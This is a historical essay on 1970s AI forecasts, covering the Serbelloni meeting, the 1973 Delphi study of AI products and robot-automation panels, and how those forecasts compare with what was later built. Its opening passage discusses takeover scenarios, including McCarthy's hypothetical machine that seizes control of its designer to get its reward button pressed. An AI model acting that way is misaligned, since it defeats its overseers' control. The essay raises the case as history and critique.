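In another scenario, robots develop a desire for freedom or power. McCarthy doubted that anyone would program such a desire into them, because he thought it would be easier and better to have machines tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints.

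In the last scenario, people let computers make decisions and are shocked by the results. McCarthy thought people could devise safeguards that would let them understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. He even expected AI to make the effects of different policies much clearer than they were in 1972.

These reassurances depended on how people built the machines. McCarthy wanted researchers to work out what intelligence is and then program computers accordingly, which he thought was the most likely route to success. He said the alternative, a system that improves itself without anyone understanding the improvements, could be dangerous without precautions. His example was a machine that controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. He added that existing efforts of this kind were "too primitive to be dangerous".

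The example is a problem for McCarthy's own argument about robots and power. Nobody has to program this machine to want power, because controlling the designer is a good way to get the button pressed. The same could be true of many other aims, so leaving human motives out of a machine is not enough to make it safe. McCarthy didn't say what precautions would be enough.

He returned to the subject in a May 1973 memorandum about government support for the field, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that people could prevent AI from getting "out of hand" if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable machine, even in a conflict between people. In this respect he thought AI was less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully in a conflict.

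McCarthy was probably right that few people would build an uncontrollable machine on purpose, but the designer of the reward-button machine builds one by mistake while trying to make something useful. If countries were in the cut-throat competition that Green listed, designers would have less time to find such mistakes.

### Enhancement and atrophy

As Michie reported it, the culture question was clearer than the takeover question in that it asked what would happen if the field achieved its goals, so someone who doubted that it ever would could still give a useful answer. But the form also offered "unaffected" as an answer, and Michie didn't report how many people chose it. His "most" could mean that more than half of everyone who answered chose "enhanced", or only that many more chose "enhanced" than "atrophied".

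The Serbelloni group had fairly specific improvements in mind. Michie wrote that mechanised factories had made products deadeningly uniform, and that intelligent ones might restore the variety of craftsmen's goods. Computers could help artists, composers, writers, architects and mathematicians. An ordinary hobbyist might build a house or publish a book, a prospect Michie expected readers to find daunting or bizarre. Better computer teaching would help the young and also help older people learn new skills. Green's outline also lists an "overwhelming" contribution to the scientific understanding of the universe.

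There was less detail about how culture might atrophy. One of the papers Michie chose for the meeting was by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computing professor who worried about how computers would change people's image of themselves. According to Powell, Weizenbaum objected to essays that looked to computer scientists for protection from computers, and wanted "human answers" to human questions. The group therefore had access to a more pessimistic view, though the poll's respondents may not have shared it.

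McCarthy thought the largest unknown about AI was its effect on human motivation. He saw this as part of a bigger question about what people would do once they knew everything about the universe and only physical law limited their power. That question included whether there would always be more to discover and whether people would want to occupy the whole galaxy. He also considered the suggestion that scientists should refuse AI's help, just as mountaineers don't count reaching a summit by helicopter. He answered that science should become a game later, if at all, because people had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help.

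The published fractions don't show how many of Michie's respondents both expected great benefits and feared a takeover. For example, if 70 percent of a group chose "enhanced" and 50 percent saw a serious risk, at least 20 percent must have held both views. If only 51 percent chose "enhanced", that minimum falls to 1 percent. Some respondents probably did hold both views, since a person can expect a technology to enrich life and still think it might go badly wrong.

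### Was 1972 too early to act?

The Serbelloni group signed a cautious joint conclusion. They acknowledged that computer science and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". They did not commit to further work. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour doubted that the time was right.

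Powell finds this disingenuous. The participants had just spent five days speculating, with a questionnaire about the future and a long list of risks. In Powell's view, forecasting let them name dangers but put off acting until machines were more capable, so that their research could continue without limits. Powell thinks McCarthy was influenced by his confidence in what AI would eventually do, and Michie more by the threat to his funding.

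Powell gives good evidence that the group had interests at stake, but its members could still have sincerely believed the reasons they gave. McCarthy wrote in the 1973 memorandum that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because ways of keeping AI under control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. This is a reasonable position if, as he also believed, researchers had not yet identified the fundamental problems. It would have been hard to write useful safety rules for a machine when nobody knew how it would work. McCarthy expressed this view in a private letter before the meeting and repeated it a year later, which suggests that he was sincere.

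McCarthy's argument for waiting has a different weakness. He assumed that people would understand AI before they had it, and could then ask an intelligent system what different policies would lead to. But he had himself warned about a system that improves itself in ways people don't understand. If such a system came first, people could have AI they didn't understand, and they could not safely rely on its advice about how to control it. Powell points out that researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic methods of the 1970s for neural networks, and that harms on Green's list came about through methods the group had not considered.

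The case for waiting was also much weaker for the danger Michie actually described in print. By his account, cities would connect their systems through ordinary computing anyway, and the danger could arise once those systems also used methods from machine intelligence to plan and make decisions. Before then, governments could have begun auditing the ordinary programs or limiting access to large databases, without knowing how to build a human-level machine. McCarthy thought the near-term uses of AI were nothing special and compared them to other advances in productivity. He expected larger social effects from home computer consoles and the information systems connected to them, but that was little reason to postpone thinking about computer systems in general.

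Michie wanted to keep pursuing the subject and asked for money for a two-year study. He also tried to arrange another meeting, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough funding or participants. After finding little interest among his colleagues, he invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Some time between 1973 and 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh course that would cover the social effects of machine intelligence and how fast the field might develop. Powell reports that the only preliminary reading Michie recommended was the paper on the 1973 Delphi.

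## The 1973 Delphi study of artificial intelligence products

In the paper that Michie recommended for his course, four authors asked when particular machines would appear, such as a typewriter that takes dictation or a factory robot that can see. Answers to these questions were easier to check than answers to Michie's own.

Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at Stanford Research Institute in nearby Menlo Park. Their study seems to have grown out of a questionnaire that Coles announced in October 1972. The questionnaire involved the Bay Area chapter of ACM SIGART and the local chapters of the World Future Society and the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Firschein headed the IEEE chapter's forecasting project, so it is fairly safe to assume that the study and the questionnaire were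 connected. The societies wanted to estimate how likely specific technical achievements were and how each would affect society. Coles considered sending the questionnaire over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet.

In the abstract of their 1973 conference paper, Firschein and colleagues described machines as "still remote" from an intelligence as complex as human thought. Their more immediate reason for the study was that computer applications were becoming more sophisticated and influential, so people needed to understand what machine intelligence could and couldn't do.

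### How the team ran the study

The team divided the field into areas, invented products that might result from progress in each, and then asked other people to judge the products. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) described the process for readers of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

The team drew up a list of twenty-one products by looking at what existing programs could do, imagining products, and revising the list until they were satisfied. They thought the exercise was valuable in itself because it made them confront the field's basic problems. They also tested a draft of the questionnaire on colleagues at Stanford Research Institute and on Delphi specialists at two other Californian organisations, and changed the questions and the list in response.

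The team took an initial version of the list to a workshop of the IEEE chapter in San Francisco, where participants played consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. In the story, the company had spent a lot of money hiring some of the best people in the field, and its board was ready to choose a first product line. The consultants had to work out whether each product was feasible, what problems it might run into, how to market it and how it would affect society.

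They agreed that at least thirteen of the products were feasible and would probably be available within fifteen years, by the late 1980s. One of the thirteen was a "machine-animal symbiont", a machine that would use an animal's brain and visual system. This agreement is rather weak evidence. The participants reached it in a group discussion, with all the pressures that Helmer had warned about. The story also cast them as advisers to a company that had already spent its money and wanted to know what to build, which would have made it awkward to tell the board to wait thirty years.

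Forty-one artificial intelligence experts took part in the Delphi study, which ran for three rounds. For each product, the team asked them for a prototype date and a commercial date, and how possible and how desirable its applications and social effects were. Possibility and desirability were separate judgements, so an expert might think it very possible but very undesirable that a government would use a machine to watch its citizens.

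During the study, the team had to define several products more precisely. They also found that interviewing experts after a round brought out comments and analysis that the experts would not have written on the form.

### The products and their dates

In the 1974 article, the team published prototype dates for nine products and described how far existing machines had got.

| Product | What it would do | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype expected |
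|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise individuals by voice, fingerprint or face | Systems struggled to distinguish more than 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices | Late 1970s |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose patients from test results and their own answers | Programs returned diagnoses or asked for more data, but each application needed its own program | About 1980 |
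| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions about goods and make up orders | Possible for about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Universal game player | Play many games, at levels from novice to master | A separate program for each game | By 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products, using sight | Robots did repetitive jobs such as spot welding without feedback | About 1980 |
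| Robot tutor | Adapt its teaching to each student | Students could ask the machine unexpected questions | Early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming data, connect facts and draw conclusions | Programs found links between facts that people had selected and encoded | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type out normal speech | About 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |
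| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Experimental pacemakers that responded to feedback | Mid-1980s |

The article leaves out the commercial dates and doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. "About 1980" could summarise answers that ran from 1978 to 1982, which would mean that the experts more or less agreed, or from 1975 to 2000, which would mean that they had very little idea.

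The experts expected all nine prototypes within about a dozen years, while only 17 of the 63 people who answered Michie's question had chosen 20 years or less for human-level machines. These results are compatible, because a person can expect a seeing robot in 1980 and still think that a machine with an adult's intelligence is 50 years away.

The team defined some of the products clearly enough to test the forecasts later. The talking typewriter had to keep up with normal speech "with an error rate as good as that of a human typist". This definition sets a standard for speed and accuracy but doesn't specify the speaker, the vocabulary or how noisy the room is. The team expected people to use the machine for office dictation and transcripts of meetings and court hearings, so it presumably had to cope with several speakers and some technical language.

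The universal game player had to handle games such as chess, checkers, Go, bridge, Scrabble, Monopoly and Kalah. Programs already played some of these well. Firschein and colleagues credited them with champion-level checkers and class B chess. Michie was less generous about checkers, comparing the play to that of a good county player. Class B was one class above the best chess program of the time on the rating scale that ACM SIGART had printed in 1972. For all these programs, however, people had worked out the strategy for each game and programmed it separately. A collection of such programs would not meet the definition, because people had to be able to teach the universal player a new game "as one would teach a human opponent". The experts expected a prototype by 1980.

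Of the nine products, the experts put the talking typewriter and the artificial organs furthest off. They expected a machine to teach before it could take dictation, which is plausible because a tutor can stick to one subject, while a typewriter has to handle whatever people say. But the team wanted the tutor to accept "verbal" responses from students. If this meant spoken answers in ordinary sentences, the tutor would need much of the typewriter's ability several years before the typewriter existed. Typed answers would avoid this conflict. Experts can easily miss such conflicts when they date each product separately.

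The experts may have expected some of the other products even later. The workshop thought thirteen products likely within fifteen years: the nine in the table, the symbiont, an automated inquiry system, a weather analysis system and a personal biological model, which would monitor a patient's body. The team didn't name the remaining eight in the article, but they did discuss machines that provide companionship and robots that move freely through city streets, which none of the thirteen seems to cover.

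None of the nine products amounted to human-level machine intelligence, though the automated intelligence system came closest. The team called it a general augmenter of human intelligence and imagined it being used in science, medicine, law and publishing. It would not have to see or move around, and people would presumably decide what to do with its insights. But a machine that could notice what matters in any field and draw the right conclusions would have a large part of what people mean by intelligence. On that reading, it was extremely bold to forecast such a system for the early 1980s.

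### The problems still to solve

Firschein and colleagues knew that forecasters tend to overestimate what will happen soon and underestimate what will happen later. They also contacted critics of the field, one of whom compared its researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of going to the Moon. The team found looking into the future exciting but wanted to balance this with "a hard look" at what nobody yet knew how to do.

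One unsolved problem was how to get a program to find a good way of looking at a task, which researchers call representing the problem. A well-known puzzle shows why this matters. The solver must try to use thirty-one dominoes to cover the sixty-two squares of a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. Trying one arrangement after another could take a very long time, but the puzzle is easy for someone who thinks about the colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the two missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Programs in 1974 could use a representation that a programmer had given them but could not find the best one themselves, which a universal game player would need to do for every new game.

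Another problem was perception. People often use their impression of a whole scene to interpret its parts, but machines usually had to start with the parts, which soon produced more possible interpretations than they could handle. Speech caused similar trouble because it is a continuous sound. The team explained that a computer can't divide this sound into words unless it knows the structure of the language and often the meaning too. A talking typewriter would therefore need more than a better microphone.

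Meaning depends on everyday knowledge, as in Winograd's sentences about the councilmen. Programs of the time could still handle only small vocabularies and narrow subjects.

Programs were also bad at ignoring irrelevant facts. The more facts a theorem-proving program had, the longer it took to prove anything. This was a particular problem for the automated intelligence system, whose purpose was to collect more and more facts and find insights in them. If its builders had used these methods, it would have slowed down as it collected facts.

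The team presented its paper in August 1973 at an international conference at Stanford, which more than 730 people attended. Other researchers there had similar concerns. In its October newsletter, SIGART (1973) reported on a session about why the field had paid so little attention to practical applications. The participants stressed that nobody yet knew how to put a significant body of knowledge into a form that a program could use. A diagnostician, a tutor and an automated intelligence system would all need knowledge in such a form. The participants did not think that applications would distract researchers from their main goals, or that people who understood the practical problems were hard to find.

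Firschein and colleagues didn't explain how the experts expected researchers to overcome these problems in six to ten years. For some products, the experts may have had a narrow version in mind. An order taker doesn't need much everyday knowledge, and companies could already build one that handled about 500 items. General Motors had shown a system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on a hub. In these cases, engineers had existing technology to improve. The dates for the robot tutor and the automated intelligence system are much harder to justify, because both products depended on general advances that nobody knew how to make.

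### Social effects and the review board

Many of the effects the team described concerned jobs. The talking typewriter could displace secretaries or change their work considerably. Automated order takers could replace some shop workers and change people's shopping habits. The team considered the industrial robot the most serious case. It could make factories safer and produce better goods, perhaps tailored to individual tastes, but the loss of production jobs might become a serious economic and social problem.

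Identification systems could protect secure areas and business transactions, but governments might also use them to monitor people. The team listed both providing new information to guide policy and monitoring citizens' actions as possible government uses of the automated intelligence system, but did not explain how a government could use it for policy without being tempted to use it for monitoring.

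Automatic diagnosticians might improve care for patients who live far from a medical centre, change what doctors need to learn, and lengthen lives enough to add to population pressure. Artificial organs could help people survive in harsh environments, but courts might have to decide when a person with many mechanical parts is dead or has become a machine. The team was more doubtful that such organs would greatly extend life.

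Firschein and colleagues also had broader worries. If machines provided conversation, entertainment, companionship and "even physical gratification", people might spend less time with each other. Machines would also take over activities that had distinguished humans from animals and other machines, which could have a profound psychological effect. Fewer people might make decisions, and people might come to depend completely on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting.

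These last two concerns resemble those Cordell Green listed at Serbelloni. But the team wrote about a "machine takeover of human tasks", meaning that machines would do work people had done before. They did not discuss machines ruling over people.

The team's most practical concern was safety. Some experimental mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure anyone who got in their way. A machine that is mobile, strong and unpredictable is especially dangerous around children. The team asked whether designers should be free to release such machines into streets, homes and offices without review. They also asked who would decide whether the rules behind a machine's judgements were antisocial, and how anyone could check those rules.

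They suggested a review board, modelled on medical safety and ethics boards. Its members could come from the artificial intelligence community, with legal, political and other advisers as required. The board could recommend laws, set standards and suggest safety guidelines for robots that work around people. It would also keep the public and decision-makers informed about possible dangers.

This proposal had an advantage over most of Michie's countermeasures because it didn't depend on further research. McCarthy's argument that people should wait until they understood intelligence better before deciding how to control it has little force against a rule about how fast a robot may move near a child. However, the board might not have been independent, since researchers could have made up most of it and judged their own colleagues' work. The team also did not say whether the board could stop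 anyone from selling a dangerous machine.

### Problems with the method

The team openly acknowledged problems with the Delphi study. An expert needed about five hours to answer all three rounds, and most had little time to spare. If the questionnaire covered all twenty-one products, the expert had less than five minutes per product in each round to consider two dates, several applications and several social effects.

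Some of the experts also disagreed with part or all of the approach. They didn't think revising the questionnaire was worth the effort, so they answered it half-heartedly. This is a particular problem for a Delphi study because agreement in the later rounds is supposed to come from experts thinking again. An expert who has lost interest can move towards the group's answer without reconsidering the question, and the result would still look like agreement. If the team followed Helmer's practice of asking anyone outside the middle range for reasons, moving would also have saved the expert from writing them.

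The team also asked the participants to rate their own expertise. Modest experts rated themselves too low and novices rated themselves too high, so the ratings bunched around "moderately expert". The team complained that this made the true experts' answers count for less and the novices' answers count for more.

Suppose an expert on speech recognition expects a talking typewriter in 1990, while a novice expects it in 1978. If the expert's answer counts three times as much as the novice's, the weighted average is 1987. But if the expert underrates their own knowledge and the novice overrates theirs, so that both call themselves moderately expert, their answers count equally and the average is 1984.

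Firschein and colleagues tried to correct for this by calibrating the answers with a technique developed by Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future. But they wrote that there seemed to be no valid way to overcome the problem, so they can't have had much confidence in it. They did not report how much the correction changed the dates.

### Rob Kling's criticism

Rob Kling, a computer scientist who had just moved from the University of Wisconsin to the University of California at Irvine, responded to the study in the October 1973 SIGART newsletter. He called it the first comprehensive study of the possible impacts of artificial intelligence and thought it deserved to be taken seriously. He was pleased that it looked at likely products. Participants in another conference session, on social implications, had preferred to discuss artificial intelligence as a kind of theoretical psychology,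 or to discuss remote possibilities such as an automated judge.

Kling then listed three flaws, although he had announced two major ones. The first was how the questionnaire described social effects. Its items included "increased utility of data bases" and "greater opportunity for censorship". Almost everyone likes better information and dislikes censorship, so the answers reveal little. An expert would need to know whose database it was and who might censor whom. For example, the same person might welcome a more useful library catalogue but fear a more useful police file.

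Kling also argued that judging such effects takes skill in sociology, politics and economics. Better databases give power to their users. If most users are government agencies, the agencies gain power over individual citizens and over groups without technical knowledge. He thought that people studying the effects of computers rarely considered such shifts, although the shifts might be large and hard to reverse.

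The third flaw, which follows from the second, is that the forty-one experts' knowledge of technology did not make them experts on society. Kling also pointed out that researchers had an interest in describing the effects of their work as mostly benign. That doesn't seem to have stopped the team from raising unpleasant possibilities, since the questionnaire included censorship and the 1974 article discussed unemployment and government monitoring. But neither the article's list of social effects nor its product descriptions mentioned weapons. Kling expected military engineers to use whatever the field produced, even if civilian sources funded all the research.

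Kling used medicine to illustrate a better analysis. The Delphi panel had given "high-potential significance" to automatic diagnostic equipment and to the personal biological model, which could help monitor patients in intensive care. Kling argued that middle-class and rich Americans could already get good care easily, while many poor people in cities and residents of rural areas went without it. Expensive machines would mostly strengthen large medical institutions and their suppliers. The patients who most needed help might benefit only slowly, and there were probably cheaper ways to help them.

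The team's later article still suggested that automatic diagnosticians would improve care for people far from medical centres. Whether they did would depend on who bought the machines and what they cost. Kling made a similar point about a new computer system for finding legal precedents. It could have helped lawyers without a large library nearby, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only bigger firms could afford it. He thought public support could make it widely available, as had happened with rural electricity.

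Kling expected that in the 1980s a powerful processor with a reasonable amount of memory might cost only a few hundred dollars, but he argued that collecting the information would still be expensive. This is a good reason for the first copy of a legal or medical system to cost a lot, but further copies can be cheap, depending on how the owner chooses to charge for them.

Kling also warned that technical possibilities do not spread automatically. The FBI could easily have updated its computerised arrest records to show how each case ended, but it didn't. The same caution applies to the panel's dates, which are forecasts of when engineers would get a prototype to work and when a company would sell the product, not of who would use it or what for. Kling suggested that a second panel of people who study social effects might have helped with those questions, though he recognised that this would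 have taken more time and money and that the team had limited funds.

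## Expert panels on robots and automation

Firschein and colleagues questioned AI experts, but four other exercises between 1964 and 1977 asked wider groups about robots and automation. These groups included people who managed computers, designed factories or sold robots. Such people might be expected to predict later dates than AI researchers did, because they know what equipment costs and how often it breaks down.

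### A machine with a high IQ

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described the earliest of the four, a Delphi study at RAND that looked up to fifty years ahead. The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half were RAND staff or consultants, and the rest included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The organisers set up six panels, on subjects from population to weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

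The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part at some point, but only 4 answered every round and 11 answered just once. Changes in this panel's median may simply be due to different people answering.

The panel dated twenty-five possible developments. It expected managers and governments to leave many planning decisions to computers by 1979, and robots to do many menial jobs, such as collecting refuse, by 2000. The median date for a direct link between brain and computer that extended human intelligence was 2010, but the panel disagreed so much that the upper quartile was 2600. The panel also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce before 1979. Employment in the United States instead grew by about a quarter during the 1970s.

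One item concerned something close to human-level machine intelligence. In the second round, Gordon and Helmer asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median answer was 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the fourth, when the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000. Some panel members had argued for an early date because they expected researchers to have solved problems such as general pattern recognition by then.

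Gordon and Helmer used this item to show how clearer wording can help a panel agree. But the new question was also much easier, since it tested only one kind of ability. The science panel considered the original wording and agreed that computers would not become the most significant intelligence on earth within about fifty years, if ever. So one study produced both 1990 and "not before 2014" as answers, depending on the wording and who answered.

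The study also measured how disagreement grew as events lay further in the future. For an event with a median forecast of *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years. The median forecast for the IQ machine was 26 years ahead, so a typical range would have been the 26 years from 1981 to 2007. The actual range was 16 years, so the panel agreed unusually well.

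For some events, Gordon and Helmer asked respondents for both the year by which they were 50 percent confident the event would happen and the year by which they were 90 percent confident. The 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent date, which for the IQ machine would be about 2011. No computer could pass such a test in 2011. The first programs that could read a mixed set of these questions, including diagrams, and answer them in English were the large language models of the 2020s, more than thirty years after the panel's median.

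Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most believed countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. They most favored retraining and the creation of new kinds of jobs, and least favored laws to protect household and service jobs from automation.

### The automatic factory

In 1970, IBM ran a Delphi study with GUIDE, an association of organisations that used its computers. According to Wylie, in *Study of Advanced Applications*, the organisers chose panel members from IBM and GUIDE's member organisations for their experience, good reputation and responsible jobs. The panel started with a list of 57 future uses of computers, added its own suggestions, and took 108 uses through all four questionnaires. At one stage the organisers asked for the dates by which each use had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance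 of arriving, as many later surveys of AI researchers did.

Between fifty and sixty people gave final dates for each of these four items about factories. The Fortune 500 were the largest industrial companies in the United States.

| Item | Required scale | By 1985 | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that designs new products from a description of what they must do | A working system | 55 | 1 | 0 |
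| Fully automated factory | 1% of the Fortune 500 | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| General-purpose robots that sense and handle things much as people do | 20% of the Fortune 500 | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Robots that test-drive new cars | 5% of American production | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The panel was more confident about whole automated factories than about robots with human abilities, perhaps because the factory forecast required only five companies to own one, while the robot forecast required a hundred to use them. Otherwise the difference seems odd, since the factory would schedule its own work, buy its own materials, change its products as orders came in, and design new ones.

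Respondents agreed most about the design program. Of the 56 who answered, 44 chose 1978 to 1980, as did 20 of the 23 who rated themselves experts. By 1980, engineers were using computers to draw and analyse their designs, but they still had to come up with the designs themselves. The predicted robots were also late. In 1985, factory robots mostly welded, painted or moved parts, and few had vision or touch sensors.

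The study's approach may explain some of this optimism. Wylie writes that it looked at the future from the user's side, "independent of technological constraints", so panel members thought more about when companies would want a machine than about how to build it. Only 15 of 51 thought the robots would need sensors approaching the human eye, although most of the others agreed such sensors would help. The panel gave more attention to money and trade unions. Of the 52 people who considered what would happen if labour costs doubled, 49 thought this would or might affect the date of the automated factory. Some also thought a guaranteed annual income would overcome workers' objections to such a factory.

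Production engineers predicted the automatic factory for about the same date. Their international research society, CIRP, carried out a Delphi-type forecast, which M. E. Merchant of the machine-tool company Cincinnati Milacron reported in 1975. Baudin (2020) quotes the main results in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*. The experts reached good agreement on 94 events, 24 of which pointed to a fully computerised factory well before the end of the century.

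Merchant summed up the forecast with three medians. By 1980, factories would widely use software that automated and optimised every step in making a part. By 1985, a central computer would run complete plants. By 1990, more than half of all new machine tools would belong to larger systems that passed parts automatically from one machine to the next.

The list of 94 events contains only those on which the experts agreed, so it may leave out the ones they found hardest to date. The 1985 forecast is hard to judge because "a reality" is vague. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Fanuc ran a machining plant almost unattended at night, which might count, although people still assembled the products during the day. The 1990 forecast is easier to judge, and it failed, because most new machine tools were still stand-alone.

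The forecast was also wrong about the central computer. Baudin points out that by 1975, minicomputers and small industrial controllers were already taking over factory control from large mainframes. The forecast therefore overestimated how much automation there would be and failed to predict how it would develop.

Baudin dismisses Delphi forecasts as "subjective group-think". That is a little harsh, because the method keeps its experts apart, and it can't explain why IBM's panel and the production engineers independently settled on the early to mid-1980s. Both groups had probably watched computers become cheaper and more powerful every year, and assumed that factories would change just as quickly. If both relied on that trend, their agreement adds little evidence.

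### Robots that can see

Evans, Albus and Barbera (1978), in *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop*, reported on a more practical exercise. In July 1977, the US National Bureau of Standards and the Robot Institute of America, a trade association, brought thirty-one researchers, robot makers and users to Williamsburg, Virginia. They included Charles Rosen of Stanford Research Institute, engineers from Ford, Boeing and General Motors, and Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation. The participants answered ten questions before the workshop, discussed the results there, and then answered again. The organisers called this a Delphi forecast, despite the open discussion between rounds.

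The participants dated the arrival of several robot abilities. "Simple vision" meant detecting edges, holes and corners, and "complex vision" meant recognising shapes.

| Ability | On sale | On half of the robots shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1977 | 1983 |
| Simple vision | 1978 | 1990 |
| Complex vision | 1983 | 1993 |
| Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the robot's program | 1986 | 1996 |

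These dates are averages, and the ones in the last column are probably too early. For complex vision on half of all robots, the upper quartile was "never", so about a quarter of the respondents must have given that answer. The organisers presumably left out the "never" answers, which can't be averaged with years but could have been included in a median. If so, 1993 is the average for only the more hopeful participants.

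Another pair of answers doesn't fit together well. The participants expected half of the robots shipped in 1990 to have simple vision, but only 23 percent to have controls advanced enough to make full use of sensors. Either they expected many robots to have cameras that did little to guide them, or they did not compare the two answers.

The participants had a much better grasp of costs. A robot for welding car bodies cost $60,000 to $65,000, and the factory had to spend another $20,000 to $25,000 on equipment to hold each car body in exactly the right place. A robot that could see where the car was might not need that equipment. On average, the participants thought that a user could justify spending $7,200 on simple vision and $16,000 on complex vision. Researchers could learn from these figures how cheap their systems would have to be, which they could not learn from the 1974 article on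 the 1973 Delphi.

The forecast of when complex vision would go on sale was quite accurate, since American companies such as Automatix were selling robots with vision systems by the early 1980s. The forecast of how fast vision would spread was much too optimistic, as most industrial robots shipped in 1993 still had no vision system.

On average, the participants expected American shipments of 3,300 robots in 1985 and 12,200 in 1990. One of them objected that past estimates had all been "far too high" and that these were too, because the economics of robots were not changing fast enough. The objection was wrong about 1985, when manufacturers shipped well over 3,300 robots. But carmakers then cut back their orders, and sales in 1990 fell far short of 12,200.

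### Engineers compared with AI researchers

Apart from RAND's question about IQ, these panels asked about equipment and markets and hardly ever about general intelligence. This suited the organisers, who mostly wanted to plan products or research. But some of the equipment would have needed a good deal of general intelligence to work. A program that can design any new product from a list of requirements, for example, has to understand how people will use the product. IBM's panel also expected that by 1985 computers would develop hypotheses for scientists and draw up strategic plans for companies, but nobody on the panel had to say whether such a machine would be as intelligent as an adult.

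Forecasts for robots that can see are the best test of whether engineers and users were more cautious than AI researchers. The AI experts in the 1973 Delphi expected a prototype for factories in about 1980. Participants in the 1977 workshop expected robots that recognise shapes to be on sale in 1983. Three years is a plausible gap between a prototype and a product, so the two groups roughly agreed, although the workshop participants had seen four more years of progress. The workshop also included researchers, whose dates Evans and colleagues did not report separately from those of makers and users.

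IBM's panel was bolder than the AI researchers. More than half of its members expected a hundred large companies to be using robots with human-like senses by 1985, only about five years after the AI researchers expected a first working model. The participants in the 1977 workshop allowed ten years for complex vision to go from the first sale to half of all shipments. Reaching half of all shipments is a stricter standard than use by a hundred companies, because a company could count as a user with a single robot, but the comparison does suggest that IBM's panel allowed little time for the technology to spread.

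Robot makers were not particularly cautious either. Those at the workshop thought that robots might be able to assemble small parts at a competitive cost within two to five years, between 1979 and 1982. Yet the engineers who discussed assembly there agreed that no suitable robot was on the market, and they knew of only one factory that used robots for assembly, Olivetti's in Italy. Hardly anyone had practical experience with robot assembly, so experience could not have made these forecasts much more reliable. One participant commented on how closely the group agreed about what robots would need for each job: "seeing the bland consensus, I would suspect that few really know what is needed".

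## How the product forecasts compare with what was built

The 1973 Delphi panel gave dates for particular machines, so its forecasts are easier to check than a forecast that automatic factories will be "a reality". The team's 1974 article in IEEE Spectrum describes nine products and gives the dates when the experts expected a prototype of each. But almost any of the products looks early or late depending on what counts as having built it.

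A forecast can reasonably be said to come true in the year when somebody documents a working system that meets the published description, even if the system never leaves the laboratory. A system counts as partial if it does only part of the job, or works only under restrictions that the description doesn't mention. In the lag calculations, "late 1970s" is taken as 1978, "early 1980s" as 1982 and "mid-1980s" as 1985, so a difference of two or three years means very little.

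| Product | Prototype expected | First partial system | First full match | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Late 1970s | Hand-measuring device, by 1974 | Voice-controlled entry at Texas Instruments, mid-1970s | None |
| Industrial robot | About 1980 | Edinburgh assembly robot, 1973 | Assembly robots with vision on sale, about 1983 | 3 |
| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | IBM dictation machine, mid-1980s | Microsoft speech recogniser, 2016 | 31 |
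| Voice-response order taker | About 1980 | Systems for about 500 items, by 1974 | Amazon's voice shopping, 2016 | 36 |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | Geography tutor, 1970 | OpenAI's spoken tutoring, 2024 | 42 |
| Automated intelligence system | Early 1980s | US Treasury system for finding money laundering, 1993 | OpenAI's research agent, 2025 | 43 |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Leeds program for abdominal pain, 1972 | Google research system, 2025 | 45 |
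| Universal game player | By 1980 | French program for board games, 1968 | None documented | 46 or more |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Jarvik-7 heart, 1982 | None | 41 or more |

Two products arrived roughly on time, and five arrived 31 to 45 years late. As of December 2026, nothing fully matched the descriptions of the other two. Several of these dates are debatable, and some would change by decades if the product descriptions were read differently.

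### The talking typewriter

A few people already talked to machines at work in 1974. Supermarket clerks could speak prices instead of keying them in, and airport baggage handlers could call out flight numbers to route luggage. These systems needed only a small vocabulary. Researchers wanted much more, and IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1973) list six papers in a session on speech. One describes Hearsay, a program that accepted spoken chess moves. When Hearsay could not distinguish between two moves, it used chess knowledge to pick the more probable one. That works well when there are only a few dozen legal moves, but nobody can list every sentence that might come next in a business letter.

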